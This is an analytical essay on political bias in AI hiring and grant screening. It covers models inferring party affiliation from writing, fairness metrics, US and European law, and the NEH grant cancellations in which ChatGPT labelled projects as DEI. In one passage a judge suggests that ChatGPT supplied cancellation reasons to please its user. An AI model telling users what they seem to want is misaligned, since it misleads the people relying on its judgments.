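*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell Democrats from Republicans by what they write on other subjects. The researchers used text from 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum. They excluded comments posted in those two forums, sorted the remaining text by topic, and asked GPT-4o and a small Llama model to guess each writer's party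 and rate their own confidence.

The researchers scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy on which random guessing would get about 0.5 here and perfect guessing would get 1. Using only texts on non-political topics, GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit when they combined its most confident guesses about each person. It scored only 0.606 on single Reddit texts, so the amount of writing matters a great deal. On Debate.org, arguments about religion were almost as revealing as arguments about politics (0.742 against 0.750), while sports, music and fashion were less revealing. Models were more confident when a text mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift. They also did well on texts with words that both parties use equally often, such as "minimum wage", which suggests that they use context as well as vocabulary.

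A résumé is shorter and more formal than a hundred forum comments, and these writers were unusually political, so a model would probably do worse with an ordinary applicant's résumé. But both models date from 2024, and a résumé lists colleges and employers that a forum comment seldom mentions. The style of a cover letter may also hint at the applicant's politics. Chinoy and Koenen found that companies with more Democrats more often describe themselves with words like "community", "empower" and "impact" than other companies in the same industry do, and applicants may pick up the language of their past employers.

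A model may make these inferences without being asked. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT remarks from invented users who never stated their politics, and its later answers followed the views the remarks implied. According to earlier work reviewed in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), models represent political perspective internally along roughly linear directions, so they can detect a leaning without any particular word. This may explain why deleting party names has a limited effect.

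No study seems to have measured how well models can infer a candidate's party from a redacted résumé. The closest evidence is from Chen and Xiao, who tested whether nine models could infer ethnocultural background. They made 620 versions of 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, varying only the section on activities and interests. Every version listed English as the only language, because earlier work had found that languages were the strongest clue. The models had to name one of five backgrounds or answer that they could not tell. They named the intended background 75.7 percent of the time overall, and every time when the cues were explicit. With the faintest cues, the rate ranged from 8.6 to 69.0 percent depending on the model.

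Even when the cues were faint, the models tended to name a group instead of answering that they could not tell. A model could similarly assign an applicant to a party she has never supported, and she could lose an interview because of it. Some groups are also easier for models to recognise than others. When Keita and colleagues tested which groups four models recognised, the models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5 percent of the time but White versions only 8 percent of the time, usually answering "cannot tell" instead. If one party's typical hobbies are similarly hard for a model to recognise, redaction will protect the two parties' supporters unequally.

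A model may recognise a candidate's background without acting on it. Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on shortlisting, but their test had little chance of finding one, because every résumé met all the mandatory requirements and most models shortlisted everybody. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised résumés for Singapore and concluded that hobbies, volunteering and languages can materially change a model's hiring decisions. The risk that models act on such signals is therefore real for ethnicity, but it has not been measured for politics.

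### Proxies that also describe the job

Only some proxies carry information about the work. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) introduces a method for separating these from the rest when a model's scores differ between demographic groups, by splitting the gap into a part due to education and work experience and a part due to names and addresses. As a rough example for politics, suppose Democratic applicants score 6 points higher on average than Republican applicants. Giving the Republicans the Democrats' typical education and experience closes 4 points of the gap, and also giving them the Democrats' typical addresses closes the other 2. The order of these changes can affect the split, so the method averages the results from both orders.

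An applicant's neighbourhood, hobbies or pronouns rarely bear on job performance, so an employer can delete them and lose almost no useful information. There are exceptions, such as rifle-club membership for a firearms instructor.

Colleges are harder to classify because they can contribute to both parts of the gap. In Chinoy and Koenen's data, 57.7 percent of graduates from a dozen elite universities were Democrats, compared with 41.4 percent of other college graduates. A model that rewards selective colleges will therefore tend to favour Democrats, even if it has no political leaning. Whether that reward is justified depends on the job. A selective degree may well predict how someone will do in a research post, but it does little to predict how they will do as a warehouse supervisor.

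Deleting a job-relevant detail because it hints at an applicant's politics removes useful information and can put one political side at a disadvantage. If an applicant has only ever managed people at a church, removing the church job removes her management experience, while a rival who managed people at a supermarket keeps his. A better edit removes the church's name but keeps the skill, so the entry reads "supervised twelve volunteers". Some hints would remain, since "eight years as a pilot" still hints at a Republican, but an application with every such hint removed would contain almost nothing about the applicant's career.

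### Equal selection rates

Because a model can reach a partisan result without any party label, some people would judge it by its results. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who are chosen, and equal selection rates require that

P(selected | party A) = P(selected | party B).

Equal selection rates require selecting the same share of applicants from each party. If 900 Democrats and 100 Republicans apply to a museum, interviewing 90 Democrats and 10 Republicans meets this standard, no matter how few Republicans end up working there.

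It conflicts with equal chances for qualified people when the parties' applicants are not equally qualified. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 interviews, and the employer interviews only those who are qualified:

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 120 |
| **Equal chances for the qualified:** interviews | 71 | 29 |
| Selection rate | 11.9% | 7.1% |
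| **Equal selection rates:** interviews | 60 | 40 |
| Chance for a qualified applicant | 20% | 33% |

If qualified applicants from both parties have the same chance of an interview, party B's selection rate is 0.6 times party A's. If the two selection rates are equal, a qualified supporter of party B is two-thirds more likely to get an interview than an equally qualified supporter of party A. Even the looser four-fifths threshold would require about 65 interviews for A's supporters and 35 for B's, giving qualified applicants chances of about 22 and 29 percent, respectively.

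The conflict is a general one. Let *q* be the share of a party's applicants who are qualified, *t* the chance that a qualified applicant is selected, and *u* the chance that an unqualified one is. The party's selection rate is *qt* + (1 − *q*)*u*. If *t* and *u* are the same for both parties, the difference between their selection rates is

(*q*(A) − *q*(B)) × (*t* − *u*).

A model that selects qualified applicants at the same rate regardless of party, and does the same for unqualified applicants, can give both parties equal overall selection rates only if the parties have equal shares of qualified applicants or if qualified people are no more likely to be selected than unqualified ones. This holds even for a model that never misjudges anyone, so better technology does not remove the conflict.

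An employer could satisfy a weaker pair of requirements, equal selection rates and equal chances for qualified applicants only. In the example, it would interview 60 qualified people from party A, and 24 qualified and 16 unqualified people from party B. Every qualified applicant would then have a 20 percent chance of an interview, but few employers would want to give 16 interviews to unqualified people.

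Equalizing selection rates can also mean treating applicants unequally. When the employer uses party to reach 60 and 40, changing a qualified applicant's party from A to B raises her chance of selection from 20 to 33 percent, which a paired test would detect. The employer can avoid this if the gap comes from a criterion unrelated to the job, because dropping that criterion for everyone narrows the gap without using party.

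### Whether the rates should be equal

The main argument for equal selection rates is that the count of qualified applicants may itself be biased. *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Peters, 2022) describes how this can happen when an algorithm learns from past decisions. If recruiters marked down applicants with conservative volunteering on their CVs, the algorithm learns to rate such people as unsuitable. If its training examples come from a place where few conservatives work, such as Silicon Valley, it may learn to do the same even though nobody marked them down. Peters adds that social norms restrain political prejudice less than racial prejudice, so fewer people will notice the error.

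In the example above, suppose party B really has 200 qualified applicants, so that half of each party's applicants are qualified, but a slanted measure counts only 120 of them. "Equal chances for the qualified", calculated with that measure, gives a truly qualified person from party A a 24 percent chance of selection and one from party B 14 percent. Equal selection rates give both 20 percent. This kind of slant is plausible, since Abel and colleagues found mistaken beliefs about the other party's productivity in their wage experiment.

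But equal rates correct the slant exactly only if the slant caused the whole gap, and the parties' applicants probably differ in some real ways. Chinoy and Koenen found that 29.2 percent of Democrats had a postgraduate degree, against 22.1 percent of Republicans. They also found that people choose work partly for its politics, and that the typical partisan would give up about 3 percent of their pay for a similar job that matched their views. An employer's Democratic and Republican applicants may therefore differ in experience or enthusiasm. The difference could favor either party, since a Republican who applies to a museum may be unusually committed to museums. An unequal rate is a good reason to examine the criteria, but it doesn't establish bias by itself.

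Another objection is that people choose their party and can change it. If supporters of party B have better odds, an applicant can claim to support party B. Peters replies that political orientation is not always fully chosen and seems to be partly biological. Chinoy and Koenen's data also suggest that sincere affiliation is stable, since moving to a workplace full of the other party's supporters had essentially no effect on people already registered as Democrats or Republicans. This answers the claim that politics is too fleeting to deserve protection, but applicants can still misreport their party on a form, and 20 American states have no party registration to check the form against.

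Someone also has to decide which groups to compare. About a third of the people in Chinoy and Koenen's data belonged to neither main party. Sweden's eight parliamentary parties would produce 28 pairs of selection rates, many based on a handful of applicants.

### What an auditor may record

To compare selection rates, an auditor needs to know real applicants' politics. Public records can't provide this for most of them, since Chinoy and Koenen could match only 40.4 percent of LinkedIn profiles to a single voter. The auditor could infer party with a model, but wrong guesses can hide a disparity. Suppose the true selection rates are 11.9 and 7.1 percent, as above, and the guesses are right 80 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to who gets an interview. The measured ratio of the lower rate to the higher rises from 0.6 to 0.75. At 70 percent accuracy it rises to 0.83, and a system that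 fails the four-fifths test appears to pass.

American adverse-impact rules do not cover political party. They apply when one group's selection rate is markedly lower than another's, regardless of the employer's intent, and the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) limits this to "any race, sex, or ethnic group". The guidelines ask employers to keep records for those groups only, but do not forbid private employers from recording party affiliation. Some state and local laws ban political discrimination in employment, so an employer who collects this data takes on a legal risk. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless a statute or the person authorises it.

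Even the existing data collection is shrinking, amid a political dispute over adverse impact by race and sex. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 to stop collecting demographic data from employers. The commission also plans to rescind its part of the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, according to the National Law Review. A federal requirement to report applicants' politics therefore looks very unlikely.

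European law is stricter. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition extends to data that reveal such facts indirectly, so an auditor cannot avoid it by inferring applicants' party from their colleges and hobbies. Explicit consent is an exception, but European regulators doubt that job applicants can freely refuse a prospective employer. Properly anonymous statistics fall outside the regulation, but to produce them an auditor must usually first link each applicant's politics to a hiring decision.

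As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act also allows providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to process sensitive data such as political opinions when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. An auditor checking for equal treatment would struggle to meet the first condition, because a paired test uses invented applicants and needs no data on real people's politics. An auditor measuring real selection rates by party has a stronger case, because those rates depend on who actually applied and who was selected.

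## When an applicant's politics may count

Equal treatment and equal selection rates both assume that politics should not decide who gets a job. The usual argument for that assumption runs as follows:

1. A hiring decision should rest on facts that are relevant to the job.
2. An applicant's political views are rarely relevant to the job.
3. Employers, and the models they use, should therefore ignore applicants' political views.

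The conclusion is too strong for the premises. If political views matter even occasionally, the first premise implies that the employer should consider them on those occasions. The argument can support ignoring politics by default, unless the employer can show that it matters for the particular job. Some people reject even this default because they think employers should be free to choose whom they work with.

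### Relevance and prediction

A fact about an applicant is job-relevant if it bears on how well they would do the job. An example from Peters shows why predicting performance may not be enough to make a fact relevant. A university trains an algorithm on former students' CVs and later achievements, then uses it to award scholarships. The records are accurate and representative, but liberal students there face structural disadvantages and tend to achieve less. When liberals and conservatives apply with identical grades, the algorithm prefers the conservatives. Peters calls this biased because people would call it unfair if the losing group were women.

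That comparison holds only if politics deserves the same protection as sex, which is part of the dispute. A better reason to reject the algorithm's choice is that being liberal did not cause the low achievement, so the algorithm penalises even a liberal student who never faced the disadvantages. On this stricter view, a fact is relevant only if it is a skill, commitment or habit that the work requires, or direct evidence of one. Following the stricter view makes predictions somewhat less accurate whenever the statistical pattern is real.

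### Objections from the employer's side

A rule against turning away political opponents resembles other American employment law, though it seems odd when employers may hire a nephew or an old friend. In *Should the Law Limit Private-Employer-Imposed Speech Restrictions?*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2022) points out that employers already may not refuse to hire union leaders, or members of a religion that condemns the employer's own. Such refusals need not be hateful or irrational, but the law forbids them to protect people's freedom to organise and worship. Volokh sees similar value in leaving people free to take part in politics, even though he gives sympathetic examples of employers who object to an applicant's views, such as a child of Cuban refugees who does not want to deal with admirers of Che Guevara.

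He is less sure that the problem is common enough to need a law. If few employers discriminate by politics, a rejected applicant can find work elsewhere. The penalties in the American and Swedish field experiments were only a few percentage points, which partly supports this argument. The argument is weaker when many employers use the same evaluator model, because the next employer may be using the model that just rejected the applicant.

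Employers also worry about cohesion. Volokh imagines a worker who earns $50,000 and produces $70,000 of value, but whose politics costs the business $30,000 in lost custom and morale, leaving the employer $10,000 worse off. Such losses can be real, since Sinclair and colleagues found that opposing politics greatly reduced people's willingness to cooperate. But businesses could once have made the same calculation about Black employees whose white customers objected to them, and American courts do not accept customers' or co-workers' hostility as a reason to discriminate by sex or religion. Accepting it for politics would also reward the hostility, because colleagues could keep someone out by refusing to work with them. A résumé seldom shows how someone behaves towards colleagues, so an evaluator model's low score for "team fit" may be only a guess based on party.

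The law protects religion even though people choose it, which weakens another objection, that people can fairly answer for their political views because they choose them. Peters grants that political views can include value judgements that harm others, and that some open aversion between opponents is healthy in a democracy. It is therefore fair to argue with someone's views or vote against them, but that doesn't make the views relevant to a job such as running a payroll.

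### Why political bias may be harder to correct

In Peters's hiring example, a conservative applies to be chief executive of an AI company in Silicon Valley. An algorithm trained on past hiring there ranks the applicant below equally qualified rivals because so few conservatives have held such jobs. Left-wing applicants can be disadvantaged in the same way. Fewer than 18 percent of American professors are Marxists, so an algorithm trained to recognise academics has few Marxist examples to learn from and may misclassify Marxist applicants more often.

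Racial and gender bias can arise in the same ways, but Peters argues that weaker norms against political prejudice make political bias harder to detect and remove. Politicians and the media openly show contempt for opponents, and he thinks this attitude spreads to settings where nearly everyone would call it improper. He cites surveys in which many academics said they were willing to discriminate against colleagues with opposing politics. Developers who label training data also have political loyalties, and may mind a bias less if it hurts their opponents. People also disagree about which views are extreme enough to deserve aversion, so developers have no agreed standard for correcting the bias.

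Applicants used to be able to protect themselves somewhat by keeping quiet about their politics. Peters thinks algorithms are removing this protection, since they can infer political views from online behaviour and photographs. In one study he cites, facial recognition software correctly told the liberal from the conservative in 72 percent of pairs, compared with 55 percent for people.

He also thinks the usual remedies work less well. Politically mixed development teams might catch more errors, but people on the radical left may avoid an industry that often opposes unions and regulation, and conservatives may feel out of place in it. Stronger norms of political civility could reduce bias at its source, but might also silence marginalised groups that need to protest loudly.

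Peters argues from psychology and did not test a hiring algorithm. The 2023 experiment by Veldanda and colleagues partly fits his prediction, since Claude favoured Democrats but showed no detectable gap by race or gender. But only one of the three models had a broad partisan gap. Peters also had in mind algorithms trained on labelled CVs, whereas a language model learns from general text. That may make his point about norms more pressing, because general text contains plenty of contempt for political opponents.

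His definition of bias covers only "contexts where this feature should be irrelevant", so it doesn't settle which jobs an applicant's politics should be irrelevant to. American courts have had to decide this for government jobs.

### The test for American public jobs

A new Democratic sheriff in Chicago's Cook County dismissed staff who lacked his party's support, including a process server and a bailiff. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that this violated the First Amendment, but said political dismissals could still be allowed for policymaking or confidential posts.

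Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Branti v. Finkel* (1980) replaced those labels with a more exact test. A Democratic public defender in New York State had tried to dismiss two assistants because they were Republicans. The Court ruled that the hiring official must show that party membership is "an appropriate requirement" for doing the job effectively. Party had no bearing on the assistants' work because their duty was to their clients.

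The Court's examples show why the old labels were inadequate. A state university's football coach makes policy, but party affiliation doesn't affect how well someone coaches. A governor's speechwriter may need to share the governor's beliefs and party commitments. An election judge makes no policy, but party is essential to the job if state law requires each precinct to have two judges from different parties.

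The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990) extended the rule to hiring, promotions, transfers and recalls after layoffs. The governor of Illinois had frozen hiring across about 60,000 state positions and required his office's permission for exceptions. The plaintiffs said his office checked whether applicants had voted in Republican primaries, given money to the party or promised to work for it. One of them, James Moore, said the state had repeatedly refused him work as a prison guard because he lacked Republican backing. The Court held that such claims could go forward. It reasoned that a government can secure good work by removing people who perform badly, and loyalty by choosing only its senior officials on political grounds.

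The dissents in *Branti* identified weaknesses in the test. Justice Stewart thought that lawyers in one office need to trust each other as partners in a private firm do. The majority replied that lawyers from different parties can have that trust. Justice Powell objected that "appropriate" was too vague to guide anyone. For example, presidents had customarily considered party when choosing federal prosecutors, yet prosecutors are supposed to act independently.

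Powell's objection applies more strongly to a language model. An employer who tells a model to consider politics "where appropriate" leaves the model to decide which jobs are political. The employer should decide this for each job beforehand and write down the reason.

### From the accountant to the lobbyist

The easiest case is hiring an accountant at an ordinary company, where a model should give the applicant's party no weight. Volokh includes accountants in his examples of employees who do not speak for their employer, and the party an accountant supports does not change the accounts.

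A history teacher's views could influence lessons, which gives a school a reason to care about them, but the school can set rules for the lessons themselves. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the Supreme Court held that Communist Party membership could not automatically disqualify someone from a post at a state university. Volokh thinks private schools must be able to tell teachers what to say in class. A school can respect both positions by setting the curriculum and judging teachers by whether they follow it. Because a model that reads only a résumé cannot tell whether an applicant would follow the curriculum, it should ignore the applicant's party. The school can ask for a sample lesson on a contested subject instead.

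Police officers can arrest and use force against people of every party, so their fairness is especially important, but support for a mainstream party is very weak evidence about whether an applicant would be fair. Membership of a group that advocates violence against an ethnic minority is much stronger evidence, because the officer would have to protect that minority. The same membership is far less relevant to how well someone would do bookkeeping, though an employer might have other grounds for objecting to it. A model can also misread the evidence, for instance by mistaking a researcher who studied the group for a member, so it should pass such an application to a person who can investigate.

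Politics is part of a campaign manager's job, much as it is for the governor's speechwriter. A manager who hopes the candidate will lose is a serious risk, however skilled. But a model that ranks applicants by devotion to the party may overlook the best organiser. It would be better to require support for the candidate and then rank the applicants who meet that requirement by experience.

A lobbyist for a cause has to argue for it in public, and past statements against it would undermine the message. The applicant's commitment to the cause is what matters, and party is a poor guide to it. A Republican who has spent ten years restoring wetlands is a better choice to lobby for a conservation charity than a Democrat with no interest in the subject. Belief matters less at a commercial lobbying firm with clients on both sides. It also matters less for the charity's accountant, so one employer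 may need to give the model different instructions for two vacancies.

### Views, conduct and skill

One entry in an application can reveal both an applicant's politics and information relevant to almost any job. Suppose an applicant for an office manager's post ran a party's local campaign, where she recruited 60 volunteers and kept within a tight budget. According to a reference, the campaign dismissed her for threatening a colleague. Which party she worked for is irrelevant, but her recruiting and budgeting skills deserve credit, and any employer may count the threat against her.

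Judging conduct the same way regardless of the cause is difficult. A model might describe one applicant's arrest at a protest as "civil disobedience" and another's as "extremism". A paired test can check for this by keeping the offence the same and changing only the cause, for example by comparing a blockade of an abortion clinic with a blockade of a military recruitment office. The model should also have evidence of actual conduct. Blunt opinions on social media are not threats and do not show that an applicant would break workplace rules.

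Some laws make a similar distinction. New York protects applicants' political activities outside work but lets an employer act on a belief that someone's actions were illegal or amounted to misconduct, according to the Volokh Conspiracy blog series *Laws Protecting Private Employees' Speech and Political Activity Against Employer Retaliation*.

### Private employers in the United States

The First Amendment restricts only governments, so the *Branti* test does not bind private companies. Federal discrimination law does not directly prohibit them from discriminating by political affiliation, according to the law firm Venable's *Political Speech and the Workplace* (2025). But Volokh notes that federal law gives some protection to religiously motivated speech, so a person who protests outside an abortion clinic for religious reasons may have a claim that a secular protester lacks. A model that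 marks down applicants for anti-abortion volunteering could therefore expose an employer to a claim of religious discrimination.

About half of Americans live in places where state or local law protects some political speech or activity by private employees, according to Volokh's 2022 article. The National Law Review lists Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania among the states with no specific protection against discrimination based on political affiliation in private jobs. The human resources association SHRM lists many states that protect some political activity, but quotes a lawyer's warning that the protection is often limited. In Georgia and Ohio, for example, it covers threats over how an employee votes.

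Many of these laws have little effect on a screening model. Some cover only the dismissal or discipline of existing employees, but a model usually rejects people before they are hired. The laws also differ in what they protect. New York's law covers running for office, campaigning for a candidate and certain fund-raising. Colorado and North Dakota protect lawful off-duty activity in general, as The Volokh Conspiracy explains.

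Washington, DC, has one of the clearest rules for applicants. The D.C. Code's *Prohibitions* section bars employers from refusing to hire someone wholly or partly because of their actual or perceived political affiliation. A model that wrongly guesses an applicant's party and penalises her for it could therefore cause the employer to break this law. The D.C. Code's *Human Rights* chapter defines political affiliation as belonging to or endorsing a political party, so volunteering for a gun-rights group would not necessarily count as one.

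The DC law can also apply to practices with an unintended discriminatory effect, which could include a model's use of proxies. An employer can defend such a practice by proving that the business could not operate without it. Higher costs, stereotypes and the preferences of co-workers or customers are not valid justifications, which rules out most versions of the cohesion argument.

DC law lets political organisations prefer people who share their politics in order to promote their principles. This exemption depends mainly on the type of organisation, whereas *Branti* requires a link between politics and the particular job. A party in DC might therefore be able to require its accountant to share its politics, even though a government finance office could not.

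### Europe and the United Kingdom

Peters describes political belief as a protected characteristic in the EU, but EU employment law does not support this. In *L.F. v SCRL* (2022), a Belgian housing company that banned all visible signs of religious, philosophical or political belief would not take on a Muslim intern who refused to remove her headscarf. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the EU's employment directive covers religious and philosophical beliefs but leaves the protection of political beliefs to national law.

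The general discrimination laws of France, the Netherlands, Poland and Denmark ban discrimination based on political opinion, while those of Germany and Sweden do not. In Sinclair and Granberg's experiment, Swedish employers penalised applicants for their party affiliation, which is not a prohibited ground under Sweden's Discrimination Act.

Belgium protects political belief, but less strictly than religion. An employer who treats applicants differently because of religious or philosophical belief must show a genuine and determining occupational requirement. For political belief, the employer needs only a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary.

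The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty, does list political opinion as a protected ground, as LawEuro's *Political or other opinion* notes. It binds states, so it affects private employers mainly through national law. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Arthur Redfearn, a British driver whose employer had dismissed him after he was elected as a councillor for the far-right British National Party. Britain then made it easier for employees to challenge dismissals over political opinion, but this does not help rejected applicants.

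Applicants in Great Britain have to rely on the Equality Act 2010, which protects religion and philosophical belief. Under the test from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), a philosophical belief must be genuinely held and more than an opinion based on present information. It must also concern a weighty aspect of human life, be serious and coherent, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society. Supporting a party is not enough on its own, although an employment tribunal has accepted a belief in democratic socialism. A model could therefore create legal risk by penalising an applicant for her stated philosophy, but not for party membership alone.

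Northern Ireland has a separate law that expressly covers political opinion. It excludes opinions that approve of violence for political ends connected with Northern Irish affairs. This exclusion is one legal answer to the problem of extremist groups.

### One applicant under different laws

Suppose an accountant's CV lists two years as volunteer treasurer of a mainstream party's local branch. The model gives her a 6, below the cut-off of 7. When the entry names a sports club instead, it gives her an 8. The lower score breaches equal treatment everywhere, but whether it is lawful depends on who is hiring and where:

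| Employer | May her party cost her the interview? |
|---|---|
| US state agency | No, because party is not an appropriate requirement for an accountant |
| Private company in Texas | Yes, as far as discrimination law is concerned |
| Private company in New York | Not if her work counts as campaigning or fund-raising; membership alone is a weaker basis for a claim |
| Private company in Washington, DC | No |
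| Private company in Belgium | Only with a legitimate aim and appropriate, necessary means |
| Private company in Sweden | The Discrimination Act does not prohibit it |
| Private company in Great Britain | Usually yes, unless the real reason is a protected philosophical belief |
| Private company in Northern Ireland | No |

An employer that recruits in several of these places could adjust the model's instructions to each location, but it would have to keep track of many different laws. Ignoring party everywhere is simpler and has almost no downside when hiring an accountant. A political party hiring a campaign manager would need a different instruction, which the DC exemption allows.

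## When the employer tells the model to select by politics

Sometimes an employer gives the model a political filter, which is an instruction to select or reject by political content or allegiance. On one view, neutrality means deference, so a neutral model applies any lawful criteria its user sets and adds no political judgement of its own. On another view, sorting people by politics is itself a political act, so a neutral model refuses to do it for anyone.

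Deference permits results that equal treatment forbids. If a party asks for its own supporters, the model should prefer them. An auditor can still test for deference by reversing the instruction together with the applicant's party. Write *f*(*x*, D | prefer D) for the model's decision on a Democrat when the employer has asked for Democrats. Deference requires

*f*(*x*, D | prefer D) = *f*(*x*, R | prefer R).

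Suppose a model interviews 40 percent of each party's applicants when it has no political filter. It interviews 70 percent of Democrats when told to prefer them, but only 55 percent of Republicans when told to prefer them. The model has obeyed both employers, but it has served the one who prefers Democrats better. The same test also detects selective refusal. A model that agrees to screen out Republicans but won't screen out Democrats isn't neutral on either view.

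The test needs an instruction with a clear meaning, such as "prefer registered Democrats". Many political words have no clear meaning, so a model given an instruction that uses one has to choose a meaning before it can defer to anybody.

### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office set up that year, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives, had awarded them. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), the federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

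NEH staff first rated grants made since January 2021 for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that new executive orders had targeted. They marked each grant high, medium, low or not applicable. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had experience making grants or judging work in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay" and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

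Fox used ChatGPT on the grants that NEH staff had marked not applicable. He pasted in each short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a factual reply under 120 characters that began with yes or no and gave an explanation. He didn't define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh never opened the grant applications.

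ChatGPT answered yes to all of these:

| Project | ChatGPT's explanation, in short |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | Celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts, 1958–1979 | Shares cultural heritage |
| An edition of surviving inscribed laws from ancient Rome | Helps people understand Roman history and law |
| A whaling museum's new hall for a whale skeleton | Creates an inclusive experience |
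| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | Shows the industry's influence on officials |
| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction | Covers an event that affected Black civil rights |

Fox copied the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the lists to the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald asked DOGE to spare any project whose rationale showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox sent most of the cancellation notices under McDonald's name on April 2, three weeks after he and Cavanaugh first met the agency's leaders. McMahon found that 1,057 of the roughly 1,477 grants on the lists lost their funding solely because of a supposed link to DEI.

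### What ChatGPT had to supply

Everyone in the case used "DEI" somewhat differently. Fox testified that a focus on one race was enough, so for him the Colfax documentary qualified. McDonald looked for a social or political viewpoint that the money would advance, and thought the documentary did not qualify. McMahon, drawing on an earlier ruling, treats DEI as the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. ChatGPT seems to have had no stable definition. It treated the word "inclusive" in the whaling museum's description as DEI, and for the Roman laws project it only restated what the project was and called it DEI.

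When the model applied Fox's criterion, its interpretation of the word determined much of the policy. That interpretation was broader than the one used by the NEH's own staff experts, so grants they had cleared went back on the list.

The rest of the prompt also made a yes more likely. Almost any project in the humanities relates "at all" to some culture or group, and a 120-character limit leaves little room to express doubt. McMahon suggests another cause, that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. Models do sometimes give users the answers they seem to want, but the evidence doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the wording. An auditor could separate them by running the same descriptions again with "at all" removed, then with DEI defined, then with a sentence saying that the user hopes to keep the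 grants.

Fox could have used a narrower definition, such as "the project's main purpose is to increase the share of an under-represented group in a job or course". The model should then answer no for the Dutch house, the concerts and the Colfax documentary. A definition makes the model's answers more faithful to the user, but doesn't make the user's purpose lawful. McMahon held that the coherence of the classifications did not matter, because DOGE had set out to remove grants for the ideas it saw in them.

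Two of the grants were almost a paired test. Drawing on the ruling, the law firm Epstein Becker Green compares a project about veterans, which DOGE kept, with one about Chinese-American veterans, which DOGE cancelled. Any two real grants differ in more than one respect, but the court saw no other difference that mattered.

### The ruling and the appeal

McMahon ruled for the grant recipients on May 7, 2026. She held that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants and that the cancellations were viewpoint discrimination, which the First Amendment forbids when the government funds private expression. The government had argued that it did not have to fund every kind of speech. McMahon agreed that Congress can limit what a programme funds and that a new administration can set lawful priorities for future grants. But in this case, officials had withdrawn existing grants over perceived views,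 and Congress had told the NEH to support work on minority cultures.

She also found that DOGE had discriminated by political association, by treating grants as suspect because they were awarded under President Biden. The spreadsheet Cavanaugh sent the agency was called "Biden Grants". The award date was a crude proxy for political association, since the NEH's expert panels and council had reviewed these projects on their merits.

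A third finding concerned equal protection. Fox's search terms and ChatGPT's explanations repeatedly singled out projects by race, religion or sex. The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, notes on its page *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* that DOGE ran no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual".

Government lawyers argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this argument and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and the government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with a DEI rationale and spared the grant. The same argument would probably fail for a private employer that blamed its screening model in a discrimination case, because the employer also chose the model and wrote the instructions.

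The agency offered to reinstate the grants at the end of June, according to Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026). The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs, told its members that the government appealed on July 6 but has to comply in the meantime. The appeal is before the Second Circuit. In November the Supreme Court declined to hear a separate case about University of California research grants that two agencies had tried to cancel over DEI, as CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the Second Circuit can still disagree with McMahon.

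### An essay question about the president's priorities

DOGE's prompt contained a political word, but an employer can also build a political filter into the application form and keep the model's instructions neutral in appearance.

On May 29, 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for US federal agencies, announced a "Merit Hiring Plan" with four short essay questions. One asked applicants how they would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities" in the job, and to name one or two that were significant to them. The plan covered career posts, which are not political appointments, from grade GS-05 up. The question appeared in more than 5,800 listings, including for a meat cutter and a laundry worker, according to Axios' *White House sued over its "loyalist" hiring policy* (2025).

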